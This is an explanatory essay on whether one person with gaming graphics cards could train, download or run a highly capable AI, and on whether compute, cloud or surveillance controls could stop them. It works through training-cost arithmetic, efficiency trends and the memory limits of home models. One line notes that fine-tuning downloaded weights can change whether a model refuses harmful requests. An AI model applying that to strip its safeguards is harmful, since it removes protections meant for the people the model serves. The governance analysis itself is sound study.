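# Could one person build a highly capable AI on consumer hardware, and could controls prevent it?

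## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

AI governance is the study of how laws, institutions and technical measures can manage the risks of artificial intelligence. Many of its proposals concern large companies, because the most capable AI systems are built in data centres holding thousands of specialised chips, and so few organisations can afford these that a regulator can keep track of them. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an interview with Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in the GPT-4 era, Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, guessed that fewer than 100 actors in the world, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months.

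If one private person could build a highly capable AI system at home, or obtain one and run it there, rules written for companies with large data centres would not address the danger from that person, even if every company obeyed them. This was Wiblin's main worry in the interview. As training methods improve, a job that once took a specialised supercomputer may become possible on a home computer. The episode summary puts this "only a decade or two" away. Monitoring every such computer would be both impractical and invasive. We therefore need to find out what one person can do with an individual's money and hardware, and what any control could do about it.

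### Training, running and copying a model

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, together with a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The numbers are called parameters or, more usually, weights. Training sets the weights. A computer runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference means running the finished model to get outputs. It costs far less than training because answering one request takes only a tiny fraction of the arithmetic used to process all the training data. One organisation can therefore pay to train a model once, and a great many people can run it.

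The unit for this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. This total is different from a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, an informal forum post, puts the speed of one GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, at about 73 trillion FLOP per second. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a card running constantly at that speed would do roughly 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. A slow machine can reach a large total given enough time, which is one reason laws that limit training set the limit in total FLOP.

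Memory is a separate constraint, and it applies to inference too. The same post gives the example of LaMDA, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters. At four bytes per parameter, the weights take up 548 gigabytes, so one would need 23 cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them. Storing each parameter less precisely reduces the memory needed.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, using a small fraction of the compute its original training took. It can teach the model a specialised skill and change how it behaves, including whether it refuses harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can do it, so it matters who holds them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A hosted model's weights stay on the provider's computers, and customers send it requests over the internet. The provider of a hosted model can close a customer's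 account, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a given level of ability needs. It improves as researchers find better methods, so a limit that stops individuals from building a highly capable AI this year may not stop them later, even if their hardware stays the same. Graphics cards are dual-use, meaning that they have ordinary civilian uses as well as seriously harmful ones. People buy them to play games, so any control on them would mostly affect gamers.

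### What would count as success

An optimising system is a program that searches for outputs or actions that score highly on some objective. This is close to what Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), an AI theorist then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called an optimization process in the draft of his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. Such a process "hits small targets in large search spaces to produce coherent real-world effects". His example is a Toyota Corolla. Almost none of the possible arrangements of the car's atoms make a working vehicle, so whatever produced the Corolla must have been steering towards one. Natural selection also qualifies, though it has no mind. The definition does not specify what the system steers towards, and Yudkowsky warns against assuming that a system will do something because it could. He also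 thinks an accidental catastrophe deserves more worry than a deliberate one, since few people would knowingly destroy the world. Someone who builds such a system at home may mean no harm but be wrong about what it is steering towards.

A "highly capable" system performs at or above the level of a human expert across many domains. A chess engine that beats every human player doesn't qualify, because it works in only one domain. Nor does a chatbot that covers every subject but falls short of expert level. To check whether a system qualifies, an evaluator would choose the domains beforehand, give the same tasks to the system and to working professionals, and compare the results.

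Consumer-scale resources are what one private person can buy or rent without an institution's backing, meaning one to a few gaming graphics cards or about $10,000 of rented computing. This limit is somewhat arbitrary, but the question can't be answered without one. It excludes computing power that belongs to someone else, such as a company cluster that an employee borrows or thousands of computers that a criminal hijacks, though both are real problems.

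None of this settles what is possible in principle. The forum post tries to put bounds on the smallest computer that could run a dangerous general AI, but its bounds differ by a factor of 2.4 trillion. Its author is nearly certain that a Commodore 64, at 25,000 FLOP per second, is safe and that a top-ten supercomputer, at 60 quadrillion, is dangerous. The upper figure rests on an estimate of the human brain's computing power that the author concedes is "a bit of a conjecture". A footnote reports Yudkowsky's own guess that a home computer from 1995 might be enough. Such guesses are about methods nobody has yet, so no experiment today could refute them, but we can test what a person could do with methods that exist or that present trends would soon bring.

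Arguments on this subject also tend to mix up three levels of ability. The lowest is harmful narrow use, such as writing convincing fraud emails or making fake intimate images. This needs no general ability, and the fact that a home computer can do it is no evidence that it can reach the other two levels. The second is frontier-level general ability, which means matching the most capable models that exist at a given date. The third is superhuman ability, which Yudkowsky mostly has in mind and which means outperforming the best human experts at nearly everything.

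The frontier keeps advancing, while "at or above expert level" stays roughly fixed, so a model on a home computer could be highly capable and still be years behind the frontier. The damage it could help to do depends on its own capabilities, which newer models elsewhere do not reduce. Those newer models may help with defence, though. In the interview, Heim takes some comfort from the thought that governments and large companies would have better systems than any amateur and could use them to protect everyone else. Wiblin pictures the defending systems fighting the others faster than any human could follow, and the summary calls the prospect "more terrifying than reassuring".

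### Three routes open to one person

A person could train a model from scratch. This is the only route that is building in the strict sense, and it is the most demanding, since the person must supply the computing power, the data and the know-how. It requires nobody's permission, and if the person already has the hardware, no supplier or provider needs to know about the project.

The person could instead download an open-weight model and modify it. Somebody else, usually a large company, has already paid for the training, so the person needs only enough memory to run the model and, if they fine-tune it, some computing power. A control on training can affect this route only by changing which models companies train and release.

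The person could also use a hosted model and own no special hardware. This may give access to the strongest models, but the provider can in principle check who the customer is, refuse a request or end the account. Renting chips is different from renting a finished model, although both are called cloud computing. According to Heim, a company that rents out chips learns little more than how many chips a customer used and for how many hours, because its business depends on not looking at what customers run. The provider of a hosted model receives the customer's requests on its own system.

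### Where the worry comes from

The fear that technology will let individuals cause great destruction is older than current AI. Its best-known short statement is Yudkowsky's remark that every 18 months, "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one ...", which *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* quotes as Moore's Law for Mad Science. The article reads the remark as a tongue-in-cheek nod to Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder who predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would grow steadily. The one-point figure isn't a measurement and can't be used as an estimate. The remark's serious point is that knowledge that once took exceptional talent gets built into tools and instructions, which less talented people can then use. But it treats intelligence as the obstacle, and often the obstacle is something else, such as materials, since even a brilliant physicist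 can't make a nuclear bomb without fissile material.

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asks what would have happened without this obstacle, if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. In his scenario, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, makes this discovery and tries to contain it.

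In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard could try to keep the discovery secret, but he would have to tell colleagues why they should stay quiet, and others would make the discovery anyway. The government could ban nuclear physics, but expelled students would wonder why, and some would work it out. The government could also try to confiscate glass, batteries and metal, but these are everywhere. Bostrom thinks many cities would be destroyed in the process and any order that survived would depend on informants, police raids and constant monitoring, an outcome he calls optimistic.

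Bostrom generalises from this "easy nukes" story. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is one in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing illegal things, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely enough that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual. He finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

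In Bostrom's argument, greater harm from each use of a technology can make up for the technology being harder to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that civilisation would be in danger. If the same team could instead spend the year making a disease that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilisation to fall within a few years. So even if a dangerous AI system were shown to be hard for one person to build, one would still need to know how much harm a single success could do before dismissing the worry.

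### Five things a control can act on

Szilard's failures, and the remedies that Bostrom goes on to consider, sort by what each of them tries to get hold of.

| A control acts on | For example | It works only if |
|---|---|---|
| Material | limits on sales of a chemical that bomb-makers need | the material is scarce or has few sellers |
| Equipment | restrictions on AI chips or DNA synthesis machines | few firms make it and amateurs cannot |
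| Information | secrecy about a weapon design, or about a model's weights | nobody leaks it or rediscovers it |
| Service | a cloud company's power to cut off a customer | the customer cannot do the same work at home |
| Person | licences, background checks, surveillance | the authorities can spot the dangerous person in time |

Controls work best at a chokepoint, a step that every route to the dangerous product must pass and that few parties control. Obtaining plutonium is a chokepoint, but obtaining the glass in Bostrom's story is not, because anyone can get it. Some of AI's inputs are similarly scarce and others are easy to get. Heim argues for governing computing power because algorithms and data copy easily, while an advanced chip is a physical object that comes from a small number of sources and that two people cannot use fully at once. He counts cloud computing as a further chokepoint,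 since a provider can withdraw access at any moment, while a seller can do very little about a chip it has already shipped abroad. These arguments hold for projects that need a thousand data-centre chips, but if a project fits on hardware already in people's homes, computing power starts to look too widely available to be a chokepoint.

When materials, equipment and information can't be controlled, the only remaining target for controls is the person. Changing people's motives would help little. Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause a catastrophe even at great cost to themselves, would cut the risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a catastrophe would require one such person or thousands. Halving their number reduces it by about 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is between a twentieth and a tenth of the range if the uncertainty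 spans three to six orders of magnitude.

So he turns to surveillance. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the feed in real time and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can send the police. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world output to cover everyone. Encryption would not prevent the monitoring, because the cameras would record what people type and what is on their screens. He argues that the system would have to exist before anyone needed it, perhaps on standby, because a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to react.

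The most serious objection is to the standby system, and Bostrom quotes it himself, from Julian Sanchez (2013). Sanchez imagines compulsory cameras in every home that officials switch on only with a warrant and use scrupulously for years. The system would be hard to dismantle, and sooner or later it could fall to people who would use it against the public out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgement. Bostrom replies that the system could be designed to run only with the consent of several independent parties, and that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one in a crisis. He admits that more study is needed to tell whether such safeguards would work in practice. His reply seems weak given his own third premise. If human motives vary so widely that a few people in every million would destroy civilisation, the officers and governments running the cameras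 come from that same population, and they would have a tool that nobody has had before.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says that he has hardly discussed the drawbacks of surveillance and does not judge whether it would be desirable on balance. He would begin with partial measures in the fields where trouble seems most likely. For biotechnology, he suggests tracking key materials and equipment, screening staff in some laboratories, and tightening know-your-customer checks, which require suppliers to establish who a buyer is and to report suspicious use. He expects these measures to cover only some of the possible dangers, and perhaps only for a time.

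## Training a model from scratch on one gaming graphics card

How far one card gets towards training a modern model can be calculated from the card's speed, the share of that speed that training actually uses, and the number of FLOP used to train the target model.

The RTX 5090, NVIDIA's top gaming card, launched at $1,999, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*. A card's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Most training uses 16-bit numbers, for which HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* lists 209.5 trillion operations a second, a specification also quoted by a user of NVIDIA's developer forum in *Rtx 5090 Peak BF16 Tensor TFLOPS*. NVIDIA's product page, *GeForce RTX 5090*, lists 3,352 trillion, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes that the card can skip half of the multiplications because they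 involve a zero. Someone training from scratch can't normally count on either condition. Some laboratories do part of the work in 8-bit numbers, which would at best double the 16-bit speed.

No card keeps up its top speed for long, because it spends much of its time waiting for numbers to arrive from memory. Forty per cent is a fair allowance for a well-run job, so the total over a year's worth of seconds is:

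209.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

OpenAI has never published the training compute of GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, but outsiders usually put it at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One card would need about 7,500 years to do that much computation, and four would need 1,900. Even running nonstop at its full rated speed, one card would need 3,000 years.

Renting doesn't help much. An H100, the data-centre chip, does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At $3 an hour, $10,000 buys 3,333 hours, which at the same 40 per cent utilisation gives 4.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, a little under two years' work for the gaming card. GPT-4's total is about 4,200 times larger and would cost some $42 million at that price. Rental prices vary considerably, but even at half the price, GPT-4's total would be 2,100 times what the person could afford.

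### What such budgets do buy

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, publishes training code that individuals can use. His nanochat project, released in October 2025, trains a small chatbot in about four hours on eight rented H100s, for around $100. Karpathy says talking to it is like talking to a kindergartener. By early 2026, he had used the same code to train a model for about $73 that matched the test scores of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The same training run would take about five days on one RTX 5090. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) puts the cost of training the original GPT-2 at $25,000 to $50,000, but that range comes from a technology website and may not be reliable. GPT-2 could write a plausible paragraph, but it was nowhere near expert level at anything.

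A full year of training on one card would produce a better language model, though still a small one. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word), and a common rule of thumb is to train on twenty tokens per parameter. By that rule, the year's 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP is enough to train a model of about 4.7 billion parameters on 94 billion tokens.

Engineers have had more success getting around the memory limit. The usual training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because it stores the weights, the latest corrections to them and running averages of past corrections. A model with two billion parameters therefore fills the 5090's 32 gigabytes. But software can keep most of the model in the computer's ordinary memory, or on its disk, and move one layer at a time onto the card. A single card can then train a model with 100 billion parameters, in the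 sense that it can calculate a correct adjustment to every weight.

The card still has to do the arithmetic. At twenty tokens per parameter, training a model of that size takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 450 years on the card. The key detail in any report of training a very large model on one card is therefore the number of tokens used. Ten million tokens would take about 20 hours, plus the time needed to move weights back and forth. That many tokens may be plenty for fine-tuning an existing model, but it's a tiny fraction of what training from scratch requires.

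### How fast the requirement falls

The 7,500-year training time would fall as hardware and training methods improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. At that rate, cutting the training time from 7,500 years to one would take 34 years of hardware progress. Better training methods reduce the computation needed much faster, but researchers disagree widely about how much faster.

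The standard estimate is about threefold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. The measure was loss, which is how badly a model predicts each next token. They began with a known scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that no model can get below, and the other letters are constants fitted to data. The study then let each parameter and token count for more each year, and found the growth rate that best fitted the results. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

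Predicting text is not what most people want from a model, and individual benchmarks go out of date quickly because models soon score near 100 per cent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this by combining many benchmarks. They gave each model one number for capability and each benchmark one number for difficulty, and assumed that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. Using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, they could place models on one scale even if those models had never been tested on the same benchmark.

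The resulting rate is about sixfold a year, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Two other ways of analysing the data gave tenfold and twentyfold.

The essay's table also lists an estimate by Aaron Scher (2025), who tracked how quickly the least training compute used to reach each level on a combined benchmark index fell. For models from 2023 to 2025, his median is a 16-fold drop per year. A weighted average of the same rates, which gives the faster declines more influence, is nearly 60-fold.

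| Yearly gain | Basis | Years to close the gap, one card | Years to close the gap, $10,000 of H100 time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues: text prediction | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| 6× | Ho, Denain and colleagues: joined benchmarks | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 16× | Scher: median slope | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 60× | Scher: weighted average slope | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The card would need one further year for the training run itself.

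The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The threefold figure leaves out post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and to reason at length. The higher figures include some of it, along with some training aimed at the benchmarks themselves. A model that reasons at length also shifts some of its computation from training to inference, so its training compute slightly understates the total it needs.

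The estimates are also statistically weak. When a trend line rests on two or three models, one unusual pair can badly distort it. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and scored similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. That pair alone would imply a fivefold efficiency gain in a month, or about 240 million-fold in a year. The 2024 estimate avoids this problem but assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date, which is false and could badly bias the result. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's essay and is first author of both papers, now guesses about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50, but says his guess might change from day to day.

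The fast estimates may not apply to a person working alone, because they include gains from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities for 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Estimates of efficiency usually count only the small model's compute and leave out the teacher's, so distillation appears as a large gain in method. A person who distils has not really built a model from scratch, and the fall in cost depends on others continuing to pay for large models and give access to them.

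The table's years are for matching GPT-4, which was impressive in 2023 but falls far short of expert-level ability across many domains. Ho, Denain and colleagues give a formula that converts their capability scores into the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time. The formula gives about four minutes for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5.

### Gains that depend on scale

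All of these extrapolations assume that a better method helps a small budget as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and swapped individual improvements back to their older versions to see how much compute each one saved. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold combined gain over the older LSTM design, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

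Even with generous allowances for improvements that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues didn't test, such as better data, the total gain came to less than 100-fold at small scale. The 2024 estimate implies 22,000-fold for the same period. Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that help more as training runs get larger. The bigger one is the move from LSTMs to transformers. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage was about 8-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolated to a 2023-sized budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, it reaches 352-fold. The other change, known as Chinchilla scaling, is a better balance between model size and the amount of data, and it adds a factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes account for 88 per cent of the gain the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

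This matters for the table because leading developers' budgets were growing over the same period. A developer who spends more each year gets more benefit each year from the same invention, and an observer who looks only at dates will mistake this for a stream of new inventions. The size of the effect depends on the baseline. A series of ever-larger models that all use the same modern design appears to become 63 per cent more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but shows no yearly improvement when compared with an ordinary transformer. Someone with a fixed budget gets only the part of the improvement that comes from new ideas.

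This result needs some care because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure extrapolates the trend by about five orders of magnitude, as Epoch AI notes in its essay. Also, a card running for a year would supply 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a fifth of the 2023-sized budget, so a model trained on it would already get most of the benefit of transformers and Chinchilla scaling. It would miss the benefit of any future invention that helps only at 10²⁵ FLOP and above.

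Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models at a scale closer to what a hobbyist could repeat. They chose one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 33 hours' work for one RTX 5090. On a set of fairly easy tests, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and the newest recipe by 3.7. Changing both cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year, much less than three. At that rate, the one-card gap would take about 20 years to close.

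That is probably too pessimistic. Patel and Han covered only public data and recipes, and left out post-training. They also think careful data selection may help small models more than large ones, and selection can't go on forever, because most of their collections are subsets of the same web scrape. Karpathy's GPT-2 result offers a rough check. The cost fell from about $43,000, within the range given above, to $73 over seven years, or 2.5-fold a year, partly because hardware got cheaper. So for someone starting from scratch on a fixed small budget, a yearly improvement of 1.5-fold to 3-fold seems better supported than one of tenfold or more. At twofold a year, the card would catch up with GPT-4 in about 13 years.

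### Whether small budgets catch up

There is an argument that this slow progress would be enough. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson compare a "meek" developer, who spends $1,000 on training every year, with a frontier developer who starts at $1,000 and multiplies the budget by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. They use a scaling law in which loss falls with compute C as follows:

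L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Because the exponent is small, each further reduction in loss takes far more compute than the last. By Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson's formula, the frontier developer's lead in loss grows to a peak of about 0.20 after a little over three years. It then narrows because both developers are approaching the same floor of 1.7. After ten years, the frontier developer is spending over 300,000 times as much as the meek one, but the gap has fallen to about 0.09. The researchers conclude that there is a limited "governance window" while large companies are clearly ahead, and that rules aimed only at total compute may not stop strong abilities from becoming ubiquitous.

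The argument's weak point is its assumption that a developer with a fixed training budget gets the full benefit of the 2.8 rate from the 2024 estimate. Two years of experiments, some of them run in part by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, suggest that such a developer gets less. A lower rate would delay the convergence but not prevent it, since the floor would still be there. Their own evidence is also mixed. The gap between the best models and those that are cheap to run closed quickly, but the gap for models of a fixed small size, which are a closer proxy for a fixed training budget, looked constant or growing.

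A deeper difficulty is whether a small difference in loss means a small difference in ability. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, several of whom worked on the earlier papers, show that the answer turns on the choice of measure. Let P(C) be performance at compute C, and suppose that one developer's effective compute grows by a factor a each year and the other's by a larger factor b. They call a measure "meek" if

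P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0

as the years t go by. Any measure with a ceiling is meek, because both developers end up pressed against it. Among measures without a ceiling, and provided that their growth is well behaved, only those that rise more slowly than log log C qualify. That is extraordinarily slow. A measure that rises with log C already fails, since the gap then grows by the same amount every year.

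Whether a cheap model can nearly match an expensive one depends on how people use the same ability. If a software engineer wants a coding assistant to succeed at jobs of a fixed length, a cheap model will eventually serve her nearly as well, because success can't exceed 100 per cent. An engineer who wants to hand over the longest job the assistant can manage will always notice the difference. Reliability is similar. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent hardly shows on a benchmark, but it cuts failures by a factor of ten. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.

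Measures with ceilings are more relevant for one person at home, because expert level is a fixed mark. On this view, the convergence argument is right about the direction, but the date is uncertain. The exception is any contest against a defender with better models, where a slightly worse model may lose every time.

### A brain-like algorithm on one card

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, starts from the human brain, which does expert-level work with limited means, rather than from improvements to present methods. He asks what it would take to run a human-level AI that learns as a brain does, supposing that somebody has discovered how to build one and has spent a few years making it efficient. By human-level he means able to do new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He estimates a 75 per cent chance that one gaming PC with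 an RTX 4090, the card before the 5090, would be enough to run such a system at human speed.

Byrnes starts from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on how much computing power it would take to match the brain. One of Carlsmith's methods is to count the signals that pass through synapses, the connections between nerve cells. He estimates that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and that each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Byrnes argues for the low end of both ranges, with at most 10¹⁴ signals a second and one FLOP for each.

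Byrnes would then cut the figure further, perhaps by a factor of 100, because running the brain's algorithm directly on a chip should take much less computation than simulating the cells that run it. Similarly, a computer can multiply two numbers in one step, but would take vastly longer to do it by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Byrnes admits that he doesn't justify the factor of 100, but even without it his estimate is no more than 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about half of the 5090's rated speed.

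Byrnes thinks that most synapses hold no independent learned information and that what a brain has learned would compress to 100 billion bits or fewer. That is at most 12.5 gigabytes, which fits in one card's memory. If each of 100 trillion synapses did hold even one independent bit, the total would be 12.5 terabytes, enough to fill 390 of these cards, and memory could be the harder limit.

Other estimates are much less favourable. The top of Carlsmith's range would require nearly 500 cards at full speed. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that, five years after its first demonstration, a human-level system would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or about 1,400 cards. Some researchers believe that evolution has built so much finely tuned machinery into the brain that engineers will take a long time to match its efficiency. Byrnes replies that a small team could work out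 the necessary design by trial and error, but nobody has done so yet, and his estimate assumes an algorithm that doesn't exist. The estimate is a reason to doubt that physics or hardware rules out a powerful AI on a home computer, but it can't support a prediction that one will arrive by any particular year.

The estimate of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is for running the system, but a person at home would also have to train it. Thirty years of experience at that rate adds up to about 9.5 × 10²² FLOP, which would take the 5090 about 36 years at 40 per cent utilisation, or cost $200,000 in rented H100 time. If Byrnes's further 100-fold reduction is right, the same training would take the card about four months. Extrapolating from today's language models gives a far higher compute requirement. Byrnes notes that their ratio of training compute to running compute is about seven orders of magnitude higher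 than the brain's, and he has no good explanation for the difference.

### Searching for the algorithm at home

If AI systems learn to do AI research, could one person set them to work on finding such an algorithm? The published debate is about laboratories, and it turns on whether progress needs experiments that use a lot of compute. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, the case for a bottleneck takes the form of an equation from economics:

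Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress, K is compute, L is the amount of research thinking, and ρ measures how well compute and thinking can replace each other. When ρ is below zero, each is partly useless without the other, so with compute fixed, Y has a ceiling however large L becomes. Estimates from the wider economy put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15. At those values, unlimited numbers of brilliant AI researchers would speed up progress by a factor of between 2 and 100 if compute stayed fixed.

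Forethought's note argues that these estimates are too pessimistic for AI research. They come mostly from industries such as manufacturing, where the ratio of labour to capital had changed by perhaps a factor of two, and they take no account of workers becoming cleverer. Experiments also need less compute as methods improve. And if progress needed experiments close in size to the largest training runs, it should have slowed over the past decade, since those runs grew much faster than the world's supply of chips. The note favours a ρ between −0.2 and 0, and gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that limits on data would slow such a process but not stop it.

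None of this carries over easily to a home computer. In the equation, the ceiling is proportional to K. With ρ at −0.2, a laboratory could reach 32 times its present pace. If the laboratory has the equivalent of 500,000 cards, a person with one card could reach at most about one fifteen-thousandth of the laboratory's present pace, even with unlimited AI researchers. At ρ = 0 the ceiling disappears, but the AI researchers still need computing power. A person with one card can run few of them, and buying their work from a provider would soon use up $10,000. The equation was never meant for differences this large, so the exact fraction means little, but the disadvantage is clear.

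The person has one advantage in that they don't need to keep pace with anyone. They need only one method that works on one card, and a card is the right place to test it. A year on the 5090 allows about 260 trial runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP each. But small trials can mislead. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues warn that an invention whose benefit grows with scale may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small test. A person with one card could run very few tests at the full size of 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

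Somebody else seems more likely to make the discovery. Byrnes points out that people do far more tinkering on small clusters than on giant ones, so a start-up or a university group might well find a radically better algorithm before a large company does. Once they publish it, or someone leaks it, a person at home can skip the search and do only the final training run. Limits on individuals' hardware would not help prevent the discovery, which is one reason a proposed AI treaty would ban certain research as well as restrict chips.

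## Downloading a trained model and running it at home

A person who can't afford to train a strong model can download one that somebody else has trained. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-20b, a model with roughly 20 billion parameters. Epoch AI estimates that training it used 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take one RTX 5090 about 210 years at 40 per cent utilisation. Anyone can download the trained model for free and run it on that card the same day.

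Inference takes little compute because a model does only about two FLOP per parameter for each token it writes. For Qwen 3.8 27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that comes to 54 billion FLOP. At its rated speed, the 5090 could do this nearly 3,900 times a second, but memory limits it to far fewer because the card has to read every weight once to write each token. According to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*, the compressed weights take up about 17 gigabytes and the card reads 1.8 terabytes a second. Unless the software predicts several tokens ahead and checks them together, this limits the card to about 105 tokens a second, which is still much faster than anyone reads.

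### What fits in one card's memory

At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes, and the 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory. Storing each weight with fewer bits, known as quantization, makes the model smaller but somewhat less accurate. A four-bit model averages about 0.54 bytes per parameter, slightly more than half a byte, because the file also holds scaling factors. AI Central's *Agents Leave the Cloud* reports that Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released in August 2026, takes up over 55 gigabytes at full precision and under 20 at four bits. It also reports Meta's claim that the compression reduces accuracy by less than 1 per cent.

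The card has to hold more than the weights. While a model writes, it keeps a store of intermediate results for all the text so far, known as the KV cache, so that it needn't recompute them for every new token. Epoch AI allows 6.6 binary gigabytes (GiB, each about 7 per cent larger than an ordinary gigabyte) for a cache covering 8,000 tokens, and 2 more for other software. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the total is:

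13.6 (weights) + 6.6 (cache) + 2.0 (other) = 22.2 GiB

An RTX 4090 has 22.4 GiB of memory, so it can hold a model with at most about 27 billion parameters. The same calculation gives about 40 billion for the RTX 5090.

Longer outputs lower the limit. Models that reason at length can write 20,000 tokens for one answer, and Epoch AI estimates that the cache would then grow to 15 GiB. On the 5090, that would leave room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters. Some techniques shrink the cache, but a model that should fit in memory may still run badly. When Tom's Hardware gave Qwen 3.8 27B its full context of 262,000 tokens on a 5090, a popular free program took about half an hour to produce the first token. The testers attributed the delay to the software, not the card.

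### How far home models trail the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that fit on one gaming graphics card perform as well as the best models of any kind did 6 to 12 months earlier. It set the size limit at 28 billion parameters while the RTX 4090 was the top card, and at 40 billion once the RTX 5090 replaced it. It fitted one straight line to the scores over time of the best open models under the limit and another to those of the best models of any kind, then measured the average gap between the lines in months.

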